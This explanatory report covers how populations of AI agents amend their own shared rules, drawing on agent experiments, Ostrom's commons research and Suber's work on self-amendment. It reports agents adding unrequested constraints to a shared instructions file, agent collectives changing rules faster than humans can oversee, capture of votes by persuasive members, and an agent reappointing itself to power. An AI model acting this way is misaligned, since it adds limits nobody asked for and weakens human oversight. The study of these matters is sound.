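# Amendment procedures for AI agent populations that rewrite their own rules

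## Agent populations that change their own rules

A self-amending agent population is a group of AI agents that act under shared rules and have a procedure for changing them. The agents propose changes, vote on them, and then act under the ones that pass. Most such groups exist in research simulations, though some working teams of agents and a few developers' side projects now have similar procedures.

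In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) built a population of six agents that could amend their own rules. The agents all ran on the same language model and started with an empty list of rules. In one version they played a public goods game. Each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the players still in the game. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments. Each proposal was a form stating whether to add, modify or repeal a rule, along with the rule's name, the exact wording that agents would read, a priority and a reason. The agents then voted yea, nay or abstain, and a proposal passed if it got more yeas than nays. The program pasted the adopted wording into every agent's prompt, under a heading that called it behavioural guidelines.

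One group adopted a rule that every player must contribute between 1% and 10% of its wealth each round, with any shortfall deducted automatically. But the game had no mechanism for deducting it, so the agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to comply. A vote can therefore change a rule's wording without changing how the game works, and a report that agents "passed a law" may not mean that anything enforced it.

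An agent here is a language model that acts through tools and keeps working towards a goal over many steps. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe its usual parts as a profile (the role written into its instructions), a memory, some way of planning, and tools such as web search or code execution. They also note that a developer could add a fact to the knowledge base of older knowledge-based software and count on it staying there, whereas a language model's knowledge sits in its trained weights, and a sentence in the prompt affects only the session that contains it. A shared rule in text form therefore has to be loaded into every agent each time it runs, and whoever controls the file, or the program that loads it, has power over the rules without having been given that power by a vote.

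In this report, the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The constitution is the population's set of shared higher rules, including those that set how rules change. AI companies also use "constitution" for something different, a document with which they train a single model. Ghoroghi (2026) writes in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that training shapes the dispositions of one model, while a population's constitution applies as the agents run and binds all of them, whoever built them.

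### Text, code and contracts

The rules in the public goods game were text, the form that takes the least effort. Anyone can read a text rule, any agent can draft one, and it takes effect when agents read it.

The second form is executable code. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five agents in charge of a simulated fishery and had them write their laws as short Python programs. A law could change catch limits, impose penalties, move resources between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove a member from the group. Before any vote, a checker ran the proposed law on a copy of the game. If the law created wealth out of nothing, it failed the check, and the agent that proposed it got an error message and up to two attempts to fix it. Once a majority approved a law, it ran every round, so even an agent that had voted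 against a fine had to pay it.

The third form is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can alter it unnoticed. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose an economy in which agents write the contracts, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge what happened and bear the consequences for the agents they own. Agents cannot write or change the most basic contracts. Ruan and Zhang argue that a company that owns all the agents can write a rule into every prompt, but when the agents belong to different people, no owner can edit a rival's prompt, so the rule has to be in a system that all the agents must use. They add that an agent's reasoning is opaque, while anyone can read the code of a public contract.

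In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider distinguishes deterministic mechanisms from those that depend on judgement, which helps explain how these forms differ. A deterministic mechanism always gives the same output for the same input, as when 51% of the vote wins under majority rule. Every system of governance mixes the two kinds. Schneider had long assumed that accountable online communities needed deterministic software at the foundation, but reports, with some reluctance, that AI agents are putting that assumption in doubt. Both kinds seem to have strengths and weaknesses. Code does the same thing every time, even when its author made a mistake. An agent can interpret a text rule sensibly in a case nobody foresaw, but it can also choose an interpretation because it is convenient.

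### Ostrom's three levels

The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, distinguished three levels of rules according to what they are about. Ghoroghi applies these levels to a building in which software agents act for the tenants, the owner and the operator.

Operational rules govern day-to-day action. In the building, the heating agent must keep each flat's temperature within a comfort band. Collective-choice rules govern how operational rules change. For example, the tenant's agent may relax the band by up to one degree, as long as the system logs the consent. Constitutional rules govern collective choice itself, including how far a power like the tenant agent's can extend. They have their own amendment procedure, which is harder to satisfy than the ordinary one. An entrenched rule is one that has this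 kind of protection or that nobody can change at all. The amendment clause is the rule that sets how rules change.

In the public goods game, the agents governed only the bottom level. The experimenters' program set the simple majority, the ten-turn interval and the limit of two proposals. If the agents had voted in a two-thirds requirement, it would have been added to their prompts, but the program would have kept counting simple majorities. In the fishery, Rehm's agents couldn't rewrite the voting rule either, but they could pass a law that removed a member and thereby ended that member's vote, so an ordinary law could change the electorate without changing the amendment clause.

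### The life of an amendment

An amendment begins as a proposal, and a rule sets who may make one and how often. A screener then checks that the proposal is well formed and permissible. The fishery's checker did this with a dry run, executing the proposed rule on a copy of the system to see its effects before the vote. The public goods game had no comparable test of what a proposal would do.

The next step is notice, which covers what voters see and how long they have to think about it. Rehm's voters received a summary of each law and a report of its dry run. Niranjani and colleagues switched off the debate phase in their software, so their agents went straight from proposing to voting.

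The vote needs an electoral roll, the list of members entitled to take part, because the roll fixes the denominator of every percentage. It also needs an approval threshold, the share that must be in favour. Many procedures add a quorum, a minimum of participation or of favourable votes without which the result is void. With a roll of ten, a quorum of half the roll and a simple majority of ballots cast, three agents can pass a rule for all ten if only five vote.

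After approval there may be a delay, which blockchain projects call a timelock, during which a human or some other body may hold a veto. The rule then takes effect as a new paragraph in the prompts, a function that runs every round or a contract on the ledger, depending on its form. Somebody has to record the old text, the new text and the votes, preferably in a tamper-evident log, which exposes any later alteration. Finally, the population or its operators review whether the change helped and undo it if it did harm. The self-revising teams in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) have a similar review step, a test on held-out problems.

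Experiments tend to cover proposals and votes thoroughly but include little detail about what happens afterward. In the public goods game, an adopted rule took effect immediately and could be reversed only by another amendment.

### *Project Sid*

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a report from the company Altera.AL, describes an early experiment that ran most of this cycle in the video game Minecraft. The village consisted of 25 agents with ordinary occupations who paid tax and voted, three "influencers" instructed to campaign for or against taxation, and one election manager stationed far from the rest. The constitution set the tax at 20% of each agent's inventory. Every two minutes, the agents received a signal and had 20 seconds to put their payment in a community chest.

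Each run lasted 20 minutes. At five minutes, the villagers and the influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. At six minutes, the election manager, also a language model, turned those opinions into a numbered list of amendments. At seven minutes, the villagers voted yes, no or abstain on each amendment, under instructions not to give reasons. The count was complete by eight minutes. A "legislator agent" then received the old constitution and the successful amendments, with instructions to write a new constitution of roughly the same length. At ten minutes, every agent received the new text, and five more tax seasons followed.

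After the villagers approved amendments, a model merged them into the constitution, and the final text became law without another vote. A language model also matched the voting results to the amendments. It received the outcomes as an ordered list and had to return the wording of the amendments that had passed. A dozen lines of ordinary code would have been safer for this step.

The votes changed behaviour. Before the amendment, the villagers paid about 20%, as the law required, whichever way the influencers were pushing. In a run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the rate to 5–10%, and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. The best evidence that the law itself caused the change comes from a control in which the agents gave feedback as before but the constitution stayed fixed, and payments did not change. The experimenters had left out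 guards and police, so the villagers complied without anyone enforcing the law.

The study was small, with four runs per condition, and used an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. One detail in its appendix deserves more attention than the headline result. The experimenters' sample instructions for an anti-tax influencer include the belief that the rate "should be around 5-10%", and that range became the village's law after conversation, public feedback, drafting and a democratic vote.

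### Where such populations exist in 2026

Simulations of societies have become longer and richer since then. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran towns of ten agents for 15 days under a constitution that residents could amend by a 70% vote. Games such as the fishery are still better for isolating a single feature of the amendment procedure, because a researcher can hold everything else constant.

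Teams of agents that do practical work are a newer case. Hwang and colleagues study agents that search the web, read large codebases and answer questions from documents. Between batches of tasks, the agents revise their own roles, prompts and team constitution. The rules exist to help the team get work done, so a bad amendment shows up as wrong answers.

Blockchain economies are mostly still designs. Rehm notes that AgentCity had reported no completed evaluation. In *field notes what is noopolis*, an individual developer, kody-w (2026), describes a network whose agents debated and ratified laws that now run as code. These include a quorum check that blocks proposals with too few votes and a procedure for exiling members by supermajority. The developer leaves open whether this is governance or "just a very elaborate config file".

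### Voters unlike people

Many lessons from the long history of constitutional design apply to populations of AI agents, but others depend on facts about human voters that do not hold for agents.

An operator can copy an agent, so the size of a voting bloc may depend on the operator's budget. The copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) argues that in markets, millions of nominally independent participants can behave like a handful if they think the same way. A lopsided vote among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that the proposal is good.

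Agents legislate quickly. *Project Sid* went from public consultation to a new constitution in five minutes, and it slowed the process to fit the tax seasons. Human procedures are safer partly because people take weeks to organise a majority, which gives opponents time to notice. Agent populations have no such delay unless somebody builds it in.

Text that agents read can also sway their votes. Rehm tested a law that removed one named agent from the fishery, keeping the code and ballot format fixed while varying a short note added to the voters' prompt. Depending on the note, between 2.5% and 91% of agents voted for their own removal. Framing affects human voters too, but hardly on that scale and on that question. This is a problem for agent populations because proposals, arguments and existing rules all arrive as text in the same prompt.

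### What can go wrong

The first danger is capture, in which a few members, or an outsider working through them, steer the rules for everyone. *Project Sid* deliberately produced capture with three campaigners. Concentrated influence is not always a fault, since authority moved to the most capable member in the best teams that Hwang and colleagues observed. But a procedure that allows this shift will also allow authority to move to the most persuasive member.

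The opposite failure is deadlock. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, the lake could not feed all five agents, so at least one had to leave or starve unless the group had reserves to share. About a quarter of all proposals in the main experiment became law, but only 1.6% did when the dry run showed the name of the agent to be expelled. The agents kept drafting these laws and voting them down, and most communities in the harsh version collapsed. Voting may not explain all the collapses, because when Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every expulsion passed, but only 15% of communities lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. A survival rate also doesn't settle whether a group that refuses to expel a member has failed.

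Harmful drift can happen without bad intent or a crisis. In spacebrr's *the agents were writing their own rules. we didn't ask them to* (2026), a developer describes finding that agents had been adding to a file of shared instructions that every agent loads when it starts. Over 30 days they made dozens of additions, all of them constraints. Each had a local justification. For example, after a bad change, one agent added a ban on touching the testing setup without a prior decision. Each agent started fresh and saw only its own edit as a change, so none could notice the constraints accumulating. This is one developer's anecdote, and the drift was towards caution, but the same mechanism would work just as well for drift away from it.

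Another risk is loss of human control. Ruan and Zhang worry about a collective that plans, executes and evaluates its own work across many owners, so that no single person can see what rules it is following. Akkil and colleagues argue that having people review everything would hold the system to human speed and give up the autonomy it was built for. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty to existing institutions, which assume that oversight at human speed is enough. In *Project Sid*, the new constitution arrived two minutes after the count, and the schedule had no step at which a person could object.

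## Whether agents should write the rules that bind them

An operator could avoid most of these dangers by writing the rules and never holding a vote. The agents would then work under a constitution that others had drafted and tested, much as employees work under a company handbook. The main argument against this comes from research on commons, which are resources that many people share, such as fishing grounds, forests and irrigation systems. Keeping people out of a commons is difficult, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Ostrom and her colleagues collected many cases in which the users had made their own rules and the resource had survived, although many policy analysts had assumed that users would ruin a commons unless an outside authority imposed rules.

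### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom began by looking for the particular rules that went with success. As Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture, recounts, her team screened more than 500 case studies and found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take, where and when. The rules that went with success at one site were different at the next, and she gave up the search. The long-lived systems did share some broader features, though, which she called design principles. In their updated form, they are roughly these:

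1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they get out.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in making and changing them.
4. Monitors, who are users or answer to the users, watch both the users and the state of the resource.
5. Penalties start very low and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
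6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

The third principle, the relevant one here, follows almost directly from the failed search. If the right rule depends on the site, somebody who knows the site has to look for it and keep looking as the site changes. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, treats every rule change as an experiment that might fail. Suppose a village limits who may fish. Fewer people are tempted to cheat, but fewer are around to notice cheating or help pay for a guard, and the harm from each violation falls on a smaller group. An analyst would struggle to predict the net effect, but the villagers can try the rule and change it next year.

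Another argument for letting agents write their own rules is that people obey and enforce rules more readily when they helped make them. In Nepal, irrigation systems that farmers built from mud, rock and sticks produced higher yields than national agencies' modern systems, which had concrete and iron headworks. The farmers met every year, made their own agreements, appointed monitors and penalised people who broke the rules.

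A review of over 100 later studies found that about two-thirds supported the principles. This evidence is correlational, and a village that can hold a productive annual meeting may run its irrigation system well for other reasons. The third principle also rarely operates alone in these cases. The Nepalese farmers had monitors and penalties as well as votes, so an agent population that has only votes is using just one of the eight principles.

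### The commons in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, moved the problem into a laboratory, where they could change one feature at a time. In each round, eight subjects divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. A player with *e* tokens who put *x* of them into the shared resource earned

*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*) · *F*(*X*)

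where *w* is the safe return per token, *X* is everyone's combined investment in the resource and *F*(*X*) is its total yield. Each player's share of the yield depends on how much that player puts in. Adding a token therefore benefits the player who adds it, while the other seven bear most of the resulting fall in returns. Game theory predicts 8 tokens each, or 64 in total. The group would earn most with a total of 36.

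When players had 10 tokens each and could not talk, groups earned 37% of the possible gain. When they could talk face to face before every round, they earned close to 100%. Nobody enforced their promises, yet players broke the agreement on only 19 of 368 occasions. In the harder version, each player had 25 tokens and could overuse the resource more. Most of the results below come from Ostrom, and the 90% figure is from her Nobel lecture.

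| Condition (25 tokens each) | Share of maximum earned | After the cost of fines | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% | – | – |
| Talking before every round | 62% | – | 13% |
| Fines designed by the experimenters, no talking | 39% | gain wiped out | – |
| One discussion, then the experimenters' fines | 85% | 69% | – |
| Group adopted its own agreement and fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |
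| Group had that option and declined | 56% | – | 42% |

Fines without discussion brought the players no net benefit after the cost of imposing them. Some players who had been fined retaliated against people they suspected of fining them. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, also found that punishment alone raised neither cooperation nor yield in a similar game.

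The contrast between 93% and 56% is the most favorable result for self-rule, but it comes from just six groups, four of which adopted an agreement. The groups chose whether to adopt one, so the two that declined may simply have contained less cooperative people. All six had also played earlier versions of the game, so the comparison with the 69% is imperfect too.

### Chosen rules against imposed ones

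*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviews 39 experiments on choosing rules and distinguishes four reasons why a group that votes for a rule might cooperate more. The rule may work no matter who wrote it. Cooperative people may be more likely to choose it. The vote may reveal that other members are willing to cooperate, which makes cooperating less risky. Or taking part in the vote may itself make people more committed, which economists call a democracy effect. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to give the same rule to groups that chose it and groups that did not.

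Some experiments found a sizeable advantage in letting people decide for themselves. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in *Choosing the Stick or the Carrot*, found that groups cooperated much more under rules they had chosen than under rules the experimenters had imposed. Ostrom's lecture describes a field experiment in Colombian villages in which villagers who faced an imposed limit on forest use, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection, took more than villagers who could discuss how much to use.

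Other studies did not find that people cooperate more when they vote on the rules. *Majority rule or dictatorship?* (Liu and van der Heijden, 2019) compared majority voting with a fixed dictator and a rotating one, and found no evidence of more cooperation under democratically chosen rules. In *Investing in institutions for cooperation* (Smith and Wen, 2017), groups that voted on how much to spend on making their contributions more productive then contributed about as much as groups whose productivity the experimenters had set.

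Letting a group choose its own rules also carries the risk that it will fail to adopt any, which imposed rules avoid. When Kesternich, Gallier and Sturm let groups negotiate over how to share a burden, the groups that agreed did better, but cooperation in those that didn't collapsed to below the level of groups that had made voluntary contributions from the start. Cooperation tends to be higher under chosen rules, but Dannenberg and Gallier decline to conclude that letting people choose is better overall, because a significant share of players never adopt a rule and often do badly.

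The four explanations apply differently to agents. A good rule should help no matter who wrote it, so that benefit is no reason to hold a vote. In a population of identical copies, a vote has few differences to sort or reveal. That leaves the democracy effect, and it isn't clear that a language model follows a rule more faithfully because it voted for it. A simple test would be to give two groups the same rule and tell only one of them that its members had adopted it. None of the agent experiments described so far made that comparison.

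### The principles as software

Long before language-model agents, computer scientists tried to build Ostrom's principles into software. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote six of the eight in the event calculus, a logical language in which events start and end facts. For example, admission to a group might give an agent the power to vote, and exclusion might remove it. A program can then work out at any moment who is a member, who holds which role and what each agent may do. In their simulations, the principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. Applying the principles also took resources, so a designer had to weigh the resources needed for measures such as monitoring against how badly the members were likely to behave.

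Later work in this tradition simulated how self-rule decays. *Constitutional Choice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) describes populations in which every agent has a duty to share in governing. Agents can undermine this by refusing to take a role, which leaves power with whoever remains, or by refusing to give one up. In another variant, the best-connected agent reappointed itself as director and gave the other posts to its contacts. The rule requiring participation could not prevent or repair this.

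In another experiment, the population could amend the rule on who counts as a citizen. When the agents were split 50–50 between two hostile types, each type won about half the time. At 51–49, the larger type won 90% of the time, and 95% with a higher quorum. This is an argument for entrenching the membership rule, since a slight majority was enough for near-total control.

These agents ran on simple programmed behaviours, so the results reflect the logic of the procedures more than how a modern agent would behave. But they show the same gap in the third principle as the expulsion laws in Rehm's fishery. Participants who have the right to help change the rules can use it to take that right away from others.

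### Letting a search write the constitution

The rules can also come from an automated search rather than from the agents or a human. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) had a program search for the best constitution by trial and error. Their test world was a six-by-six grid on which two teams of three agents gathered wood, stone and gems for building projects. Each agent could see only the squares around it. Every ten turns an "overseer" removed the agent that had contributed least, so harming a rival could be as useful as working.

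They scored each society with

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*

where *P* is productivity, *V* the fraction of agents still alive at the end and *C* the amount of conflict, all between 0 and 1, and negative totals count as zero. The overseer removed four of the six agents over 40 turns, so *V* could not exceed one-third and the score could not exceed 0.6.

The search kept three separate populations of ten constitutions. At each step, a language model rewrote part of an existing constitution, usually a successful one, and the program ran the new version through the simulation and scored it. Every five steps, the best fifth of each population spread to its neighbours. Searches with a single population did worse, averaging 0.385, and one got stuck at 0.255 with agents that spent their turns sending messages.

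After 30 steps, the winning constitution scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for one that required agents to be helpful, harmless and honest and 0.332 for one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. The winner had seven rules in strict order of priority, and the first was to deposit any needed resource immediately. Its agents devoted 0.9% of their actions to communication and other social behaviour, compared with 62.2% under the helpful-harmless-honest rules. When everyone follows the same concrete rule, an agent can predict what a teammate carrying wood will do next without asking.

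This is good evidence that specific instructions work better than general maxims, but weaker evidence that a search produces better rules than a person would. The human-written constitution consisted of three general maxims, and someone who had watched a few games might well have thought of "deposit first".

### Deliberation against evolution

Niranjani and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the evolutionary search, then compared the two methods directly. They tested three conditions: agents that could amend their own constitution, agents with no constitution, and agents with a fixed constitution that the search had found beforehand. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model.

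The experiments used three environments, all with the overseer present: a longer, 80-turn version of the grid, the public goods game, and a market in which traders with private stocks and private goals swapped goods in pairs. Each condition had ten runs in each environment, for a total of 90. Another 90 runs tested different multipliers for the common pool in the public goods game. The table gives average scores.

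| Environment | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Second series: public goods, 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Second series: public goods, 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Second series: public goods, 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

In the grid and the original public goods game, the worst run under the evolved rules beat the best run under rules the agents had written. The agents' own rules also gave erratic results, with grid scores ranging from 0.115 to 0.433. Their average lead over having no rules in the grid could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). In the public goods game, that lead was small but fairly reliable.

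Neither approach did better at trading. A good trade depends on what two particular agents have and want, which no general rule can specify in advance. The search produced only hedged advice, such as accepting fair offers. The best single trading run, at 0.511, happened to use self-written rules.

The contest was uneven because the model that drafted the evolved constitutions had the scoring formula in its instructions and could test its drafts in full simulations. The voters had a summary of how the game was going and a request to consider whether each amendment would improve "society stability and cooperation". They also had to live under each draft while finding out whether it worked. The evolved constitutions were optimised directly for a score the voters never saw, so it is not surprising that they did better.

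### The missing punishment rule

Niranjani and colleagues emphasize punishment. In the public goods game, a player could spend one token to remove three from another player. The evolved constitution required agents to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less. Across 30 runs in the three environments, the self-governing agents never proposed anything like this.

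The agents did propose penalties, and 29 of the 30 final constitutions contained some. For example, agents who fell short would lose 5% of their resources or go on a "performance improvement plan". But the program didn't enforce these penalties, just as it didn't enforce the minimum contribution described earlier. The agents never wrote a sanction that one of them would have to carry out using its own resources. The figure of 30 slightly overstates the evidence for this, because it includes constitutions from the trading game, which offered no action for punishing anyone.

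Niranjani and colleagues call this gap structural because a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, while an outside optimiser is not. Human evidence supports them only in part. The groups that Sutter, Haigner and Kocher studied usually voted for rewards, even though punishment worked better. Yet four of Ostrom's six groups, which were also self-governing, voted to fine themselves. Those players had already used fines in earlier games, and the experimenters asked them directly whether they wanted a fining system and how large the fines should be. The agents got an open-ended form, and perhaps they would also have chosen punishment if somebody had presented it as an option.

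Punishment probably does not explain why the evolved rules did so well, either. If every agent contributes everything and nobody punishes, each earns 15 tokens a round. The overseer removes one player after each of rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the six finish with 150, 300, 450, 600, 600 and 600 tokens, an average of 450. Productivity is average wealth divided by the 600 tokens a full cooperator would earn over all 40 rounds, which gives 0.75. With two survivors out of six, the score is 0.475.

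The evolved constitution averaged 0.472, so its agents must have contributed nearly everything and hardly ever punished. The threat of punishment may have kept them contributing, but the instruction to contribute 10 tokens might have been enough alone. Running the evolved constitution without its punishment rule would show whether the threat was needed, but Niranjani and colleagues do not report such a run.

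### When the multiplier falls

The other 90 runs changed the game but kept the evolved constitution the same. At a multiplier of 1.5, a player who contributes loses tokens but the group gains. At 1.0, the group neither gains nor loses. At 0.75, the group loses tokens when players contribute. If six players each put in 10 tokens, each gets back 7.5, so everyone would be better off contributing nothing.

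The evolved constitution still required 10 tokens a round, and the agents still contributed them. Agents that obey score about 0.475 however poor they become, because the score measures wealth against what full contribution would earn at the same multiplier. The other two groups adjusted and scored higher. At a multiplier of 0.75, agents with their own rules scored 0.536, those with no constitution 0.513, and those under the evolved constitution 0.477. The difference is far too large to be chance.

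This is the experiment's best evidence for self-rule, and it fits Ostrom's argument that people with local knowledge notice when a rule has stopped making sense. But the agents with no constitution noticed too. More than half of the self-governing agents' lead over agents under the evolved rules came from not having a bad instruction, and their own rules added a further 0.023.

A bigger problem with reading this as a victory for self-rule is that the evolved constitution differed from the others in two ways. An outsider wrote it, and nobody could revise it. It failed because the rule stayed fixed when conditions changed, which an attentive outside legislator could have corrected. An operator who reran the search at a multiplier of 0.75 would probably have found a rule against contributing. Self-rule is still faster and needs less computation, because a vote every ten turns takes only a few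 model calls, whereas a search takes dozens of simulations of about two hours each. The operator also has to notice that conditions have changed.

### What agents lack

Human commons have some features that make self-rule easier and that agents mostly lack. Ostrom observed that successful groups tend to admit people who live permanently nearby and have a long-term stake in the resource, because such people are easier to trust.

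People who have known each other for a long time can build reputations. The agents in the public goods game could see one another's last contribution, but they remembered only 25 messages. Long acquaintance may not be essential, since Ostrom's laboratory groups quickly made agreements and mostly kept them, but those people could talk face to face and scold anyone who cheated. Talking helped these groups, probably because they used it to agree on a rule. Kumar and colleagues' best agents already had a rule, which probably explains why they did well while barely communicating. The decision to switch off debate before amendment votes therefore looks harmful.

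A personal stake gives people a reason to get the rules right. A fisher who votes for a foolish quota goes hungry. The overseer was a substitute for this stake, since the agents' instructions warned that they had to accumulate wealth to survive, but an instruction to value survival is a weak substitute for needing to eat. In real deployments, the stake usually belongs to the principal. If the agents in Ghoroghi's building adopt a bad heating rule, the tenants get cold. Ostrom's third principle, read as giving a voice to the people the rules affect, supports letting the tenants take part at least as much as it supports letting their agents vote.

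The third missing feature is the difficulty of leaving. Farmers cannot easily move their fields away from a badly run canal, so they are better off staying and repairing the rules, and a bad reputation follows them for years. An operator can shut down an agent or replace it with a fresh copy with almost no effort or expense. Future consequences therefore do little to restrain the agent, unless the system keeps a persistent identity for each agent or holds the principal responsible.

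So the argument from local knowledge supports the third principle for agents better than the argument from compliance does. The first applies to any agent that can observe conditions its rule-writers did not foresee. The second depends on loyalties, reputations and interests that agents may not have, and nobody has yet shown that agents obey their own rules better than rules written by others.

### A hybrid

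Niranjani and colleagues recommend evolved rules for stable settings with a clear conflict between individual and group interests, and deliberation where incentives may shift. They also suggest combining the two methods, so that a search finds the first constitution and the agents then amend it as conditions change, but they did not test this.

The proposal is sensible and matches what each method did well. The self-governing agents were poor at inventing a constitution from scratch, but they responded when the game changed. Amending a working rule is also easier than designing one.

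The evolved public goods rules, however, show how this might go wrong. Suppose the multiplier falls to 0.75 while those rules are in force. An agent that tried contributing less would discover that the rule to contribute is now harmful, but it would also risk punishment, so the enforcement rule discourages the experiment that would justify repealing it. Agents that never proposed punishing one another could also make the opposite mistake and repeal the punishment rule while it is still useful. A direct test would start a population with the evolved constitution, change the multiplier halfway through, and count how many votes the agents hold before repealing the order to contribute. A control in which the multiplier stays at 1.5 would show whether they repeal it anyway.

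## Which rules can be changed, and how hard it should be

An operator who gives agents a ready-made constitution has to decide how much of it they can change. For most rules, this is a practical matter of weighing the harm from a bad change against the harm from being unable to change the rule. The amendment clause is harder because it may be the only rule that could authorize its own replacement, and a well-known argument in legal philosophy concludes that no rule can do that.

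### Ross's paradox

Suppose a constitution says that an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the members vote for it. Two-thirds of them then vote to replace that requirement with three-quarters. Nearly everyone would say that three-quarters is now the rule, but the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought the step was logically impossible. The American philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book on the problem, lays out Ross's argument as a short deduction. With the numbers above, it runs:

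1. An amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the members vote for it.
2. Two-thirds of the members have voted for the three-quarters clause.
3. Therefore the three-quarters clause is valid.

Line 3 means that an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the members vote for it. A proposal with 70% support is therefore valid under line 1 and invalid under line 3. The conclusion of a valid deduction from consistent premises never contradicts any of them, so this deduction fails. Ross held that a rule becomes law only by following validly from earlier law. On that view, the three-quarters clause never becomes law, and only a higher rule can change the old clause.

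Suber rejects the obvious objection that the two clauses are never in force at the same time, because the new clause gets its authority from the old one. The deduction models that transfer of authority, so it has to contain both statements regardless of when each applies.

Ross's second objection has held up less well. A clause that can amend itself has to refer to itself, and Ross thought self-referring sentences were meaningless. For example, asking what "this very statement is false" is about only leads back to the same sentence. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that an amendment clause has definite content because it refers to many other rules as well as to itself. Ross then narrowed his claim until it no longer covered amendment clauses. Suber adds that if self-reference did make such a clause meaningless, nobody could use it for ordinary amendments either.

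### Suber's reply

Suber accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. Forty-seven of the 50 American states have amended their own amendment clauses. No court has struck down any of these changes as self-contradictory, and no losing side has tried that argument.

*The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (Suber, 1990) argues that Ross misunderstood legal change. Law is whatever a society's courts, officials and citizens accept as law, and they do not check it for deductive validity. Ross's view also leads to an absurd result, because if every valid law needed authority from an earlier valid law, each legal system would need an infinite series of earlier laws, and no new system could lawfully start. The alternative to paradox is a rule that nobody can ever change, and Suber argues that law can tolerate the paradox but not such a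 rule.

Acceptance is a good answer for people, who can carry on without agreeing on why they are entitled to. Software needs a definite number to compare the votes with. A program can easily avoid the contradiction by storing the threshold as a value, looking it up before each count, and overwriting it when an amendment passes. This works because the program follows a separate instruction to apply whatever threshold is currently stored. Votes cannot change that instruction, so the agents have one rule they cannot amend unless they can also edit the program.

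Populations that keep their rules as text are more exposed to Ross's contradiction. If somebody adds the new amendment clause to the prompt without removing the old one, every agent receives two contradictory instructions and has to pick one. An amendment to the amendment clause should therefore explicitly delete the old wording.

Hart also distinguished two kinds of power that an all-powerful parliament might have, and a designer has to choose between them for the agents. A *self-embracing* power covers everything, including itself, so its holder can give it away permanently. A *continuing* power covers everything except its own permanent reduction. Agents with a self-embracing power to amend could, in one vote, give all later decisions to a single member. A continuing power prevents this, but it requires at least one rule that the agents can't change. Suber doubts that the distinction removes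 the paradox, but it is still a useful way to ask an operator which power the agents should have.

### Nomic

In 1982 Suber turned the problem into a game, *Nomic*, in which changing the rules is a move. Players start with 29 rules, 16 "immutable" and 13 "mutable". On each turn one player proposes a change and everybody votes. Changes need a unanimous vote at first, but the requirement automatically drops to a simple majority once every player has had two turns.

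The immutable rules can change too, in two steps. The players first vote to turn an immutable rule into a mutable one, which always takes unanimity, and then amend it like any other mutable rule. If a mutable rule conflicts with an immutable one, the immutable rule prevails and the mutable one is void. Suber's reason for this ordering applies to any constitution with tiers. If a rule passed by simple majority could override one that takes unanimity to change, a majority could bypass the protected rule without amending it.

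One of the game's rules permits changes that repeal their own authority, which Ross thought impossible. The instruction to obey the rules is also on the list, so players can repeal it too. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that this instruction belonged outside the game, where players couldn't vote to change it. Suber thought that missed the point, since if players repeal it, "they deserve what they get". An operator can't be so relaxed about agents that act for other people, because those people would also bear the consequences.

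Suber also advises players to take great care if they write a program to keep track of the game's rules, because a programmer who has to pick one reading of an ambiguous rule makes a decision that belongs to the players. Under another of the starting rules, a change takes effect in the wording the players voted on. The Minecraft village in *Project Sid* went against both the advice and the rule, because a language model merged the successful amendments into a new text that nobody had voted on.

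Suber simplified the game to two tiers to make it easy to learn. He also describes a system with any number of tiers, with a 90% requirement for one, 80% for the next, and so on. Agora Nomic, a long-running online descendant, gives every rule a "power" between 0.1 and 4.0.

### Repealing the protection first

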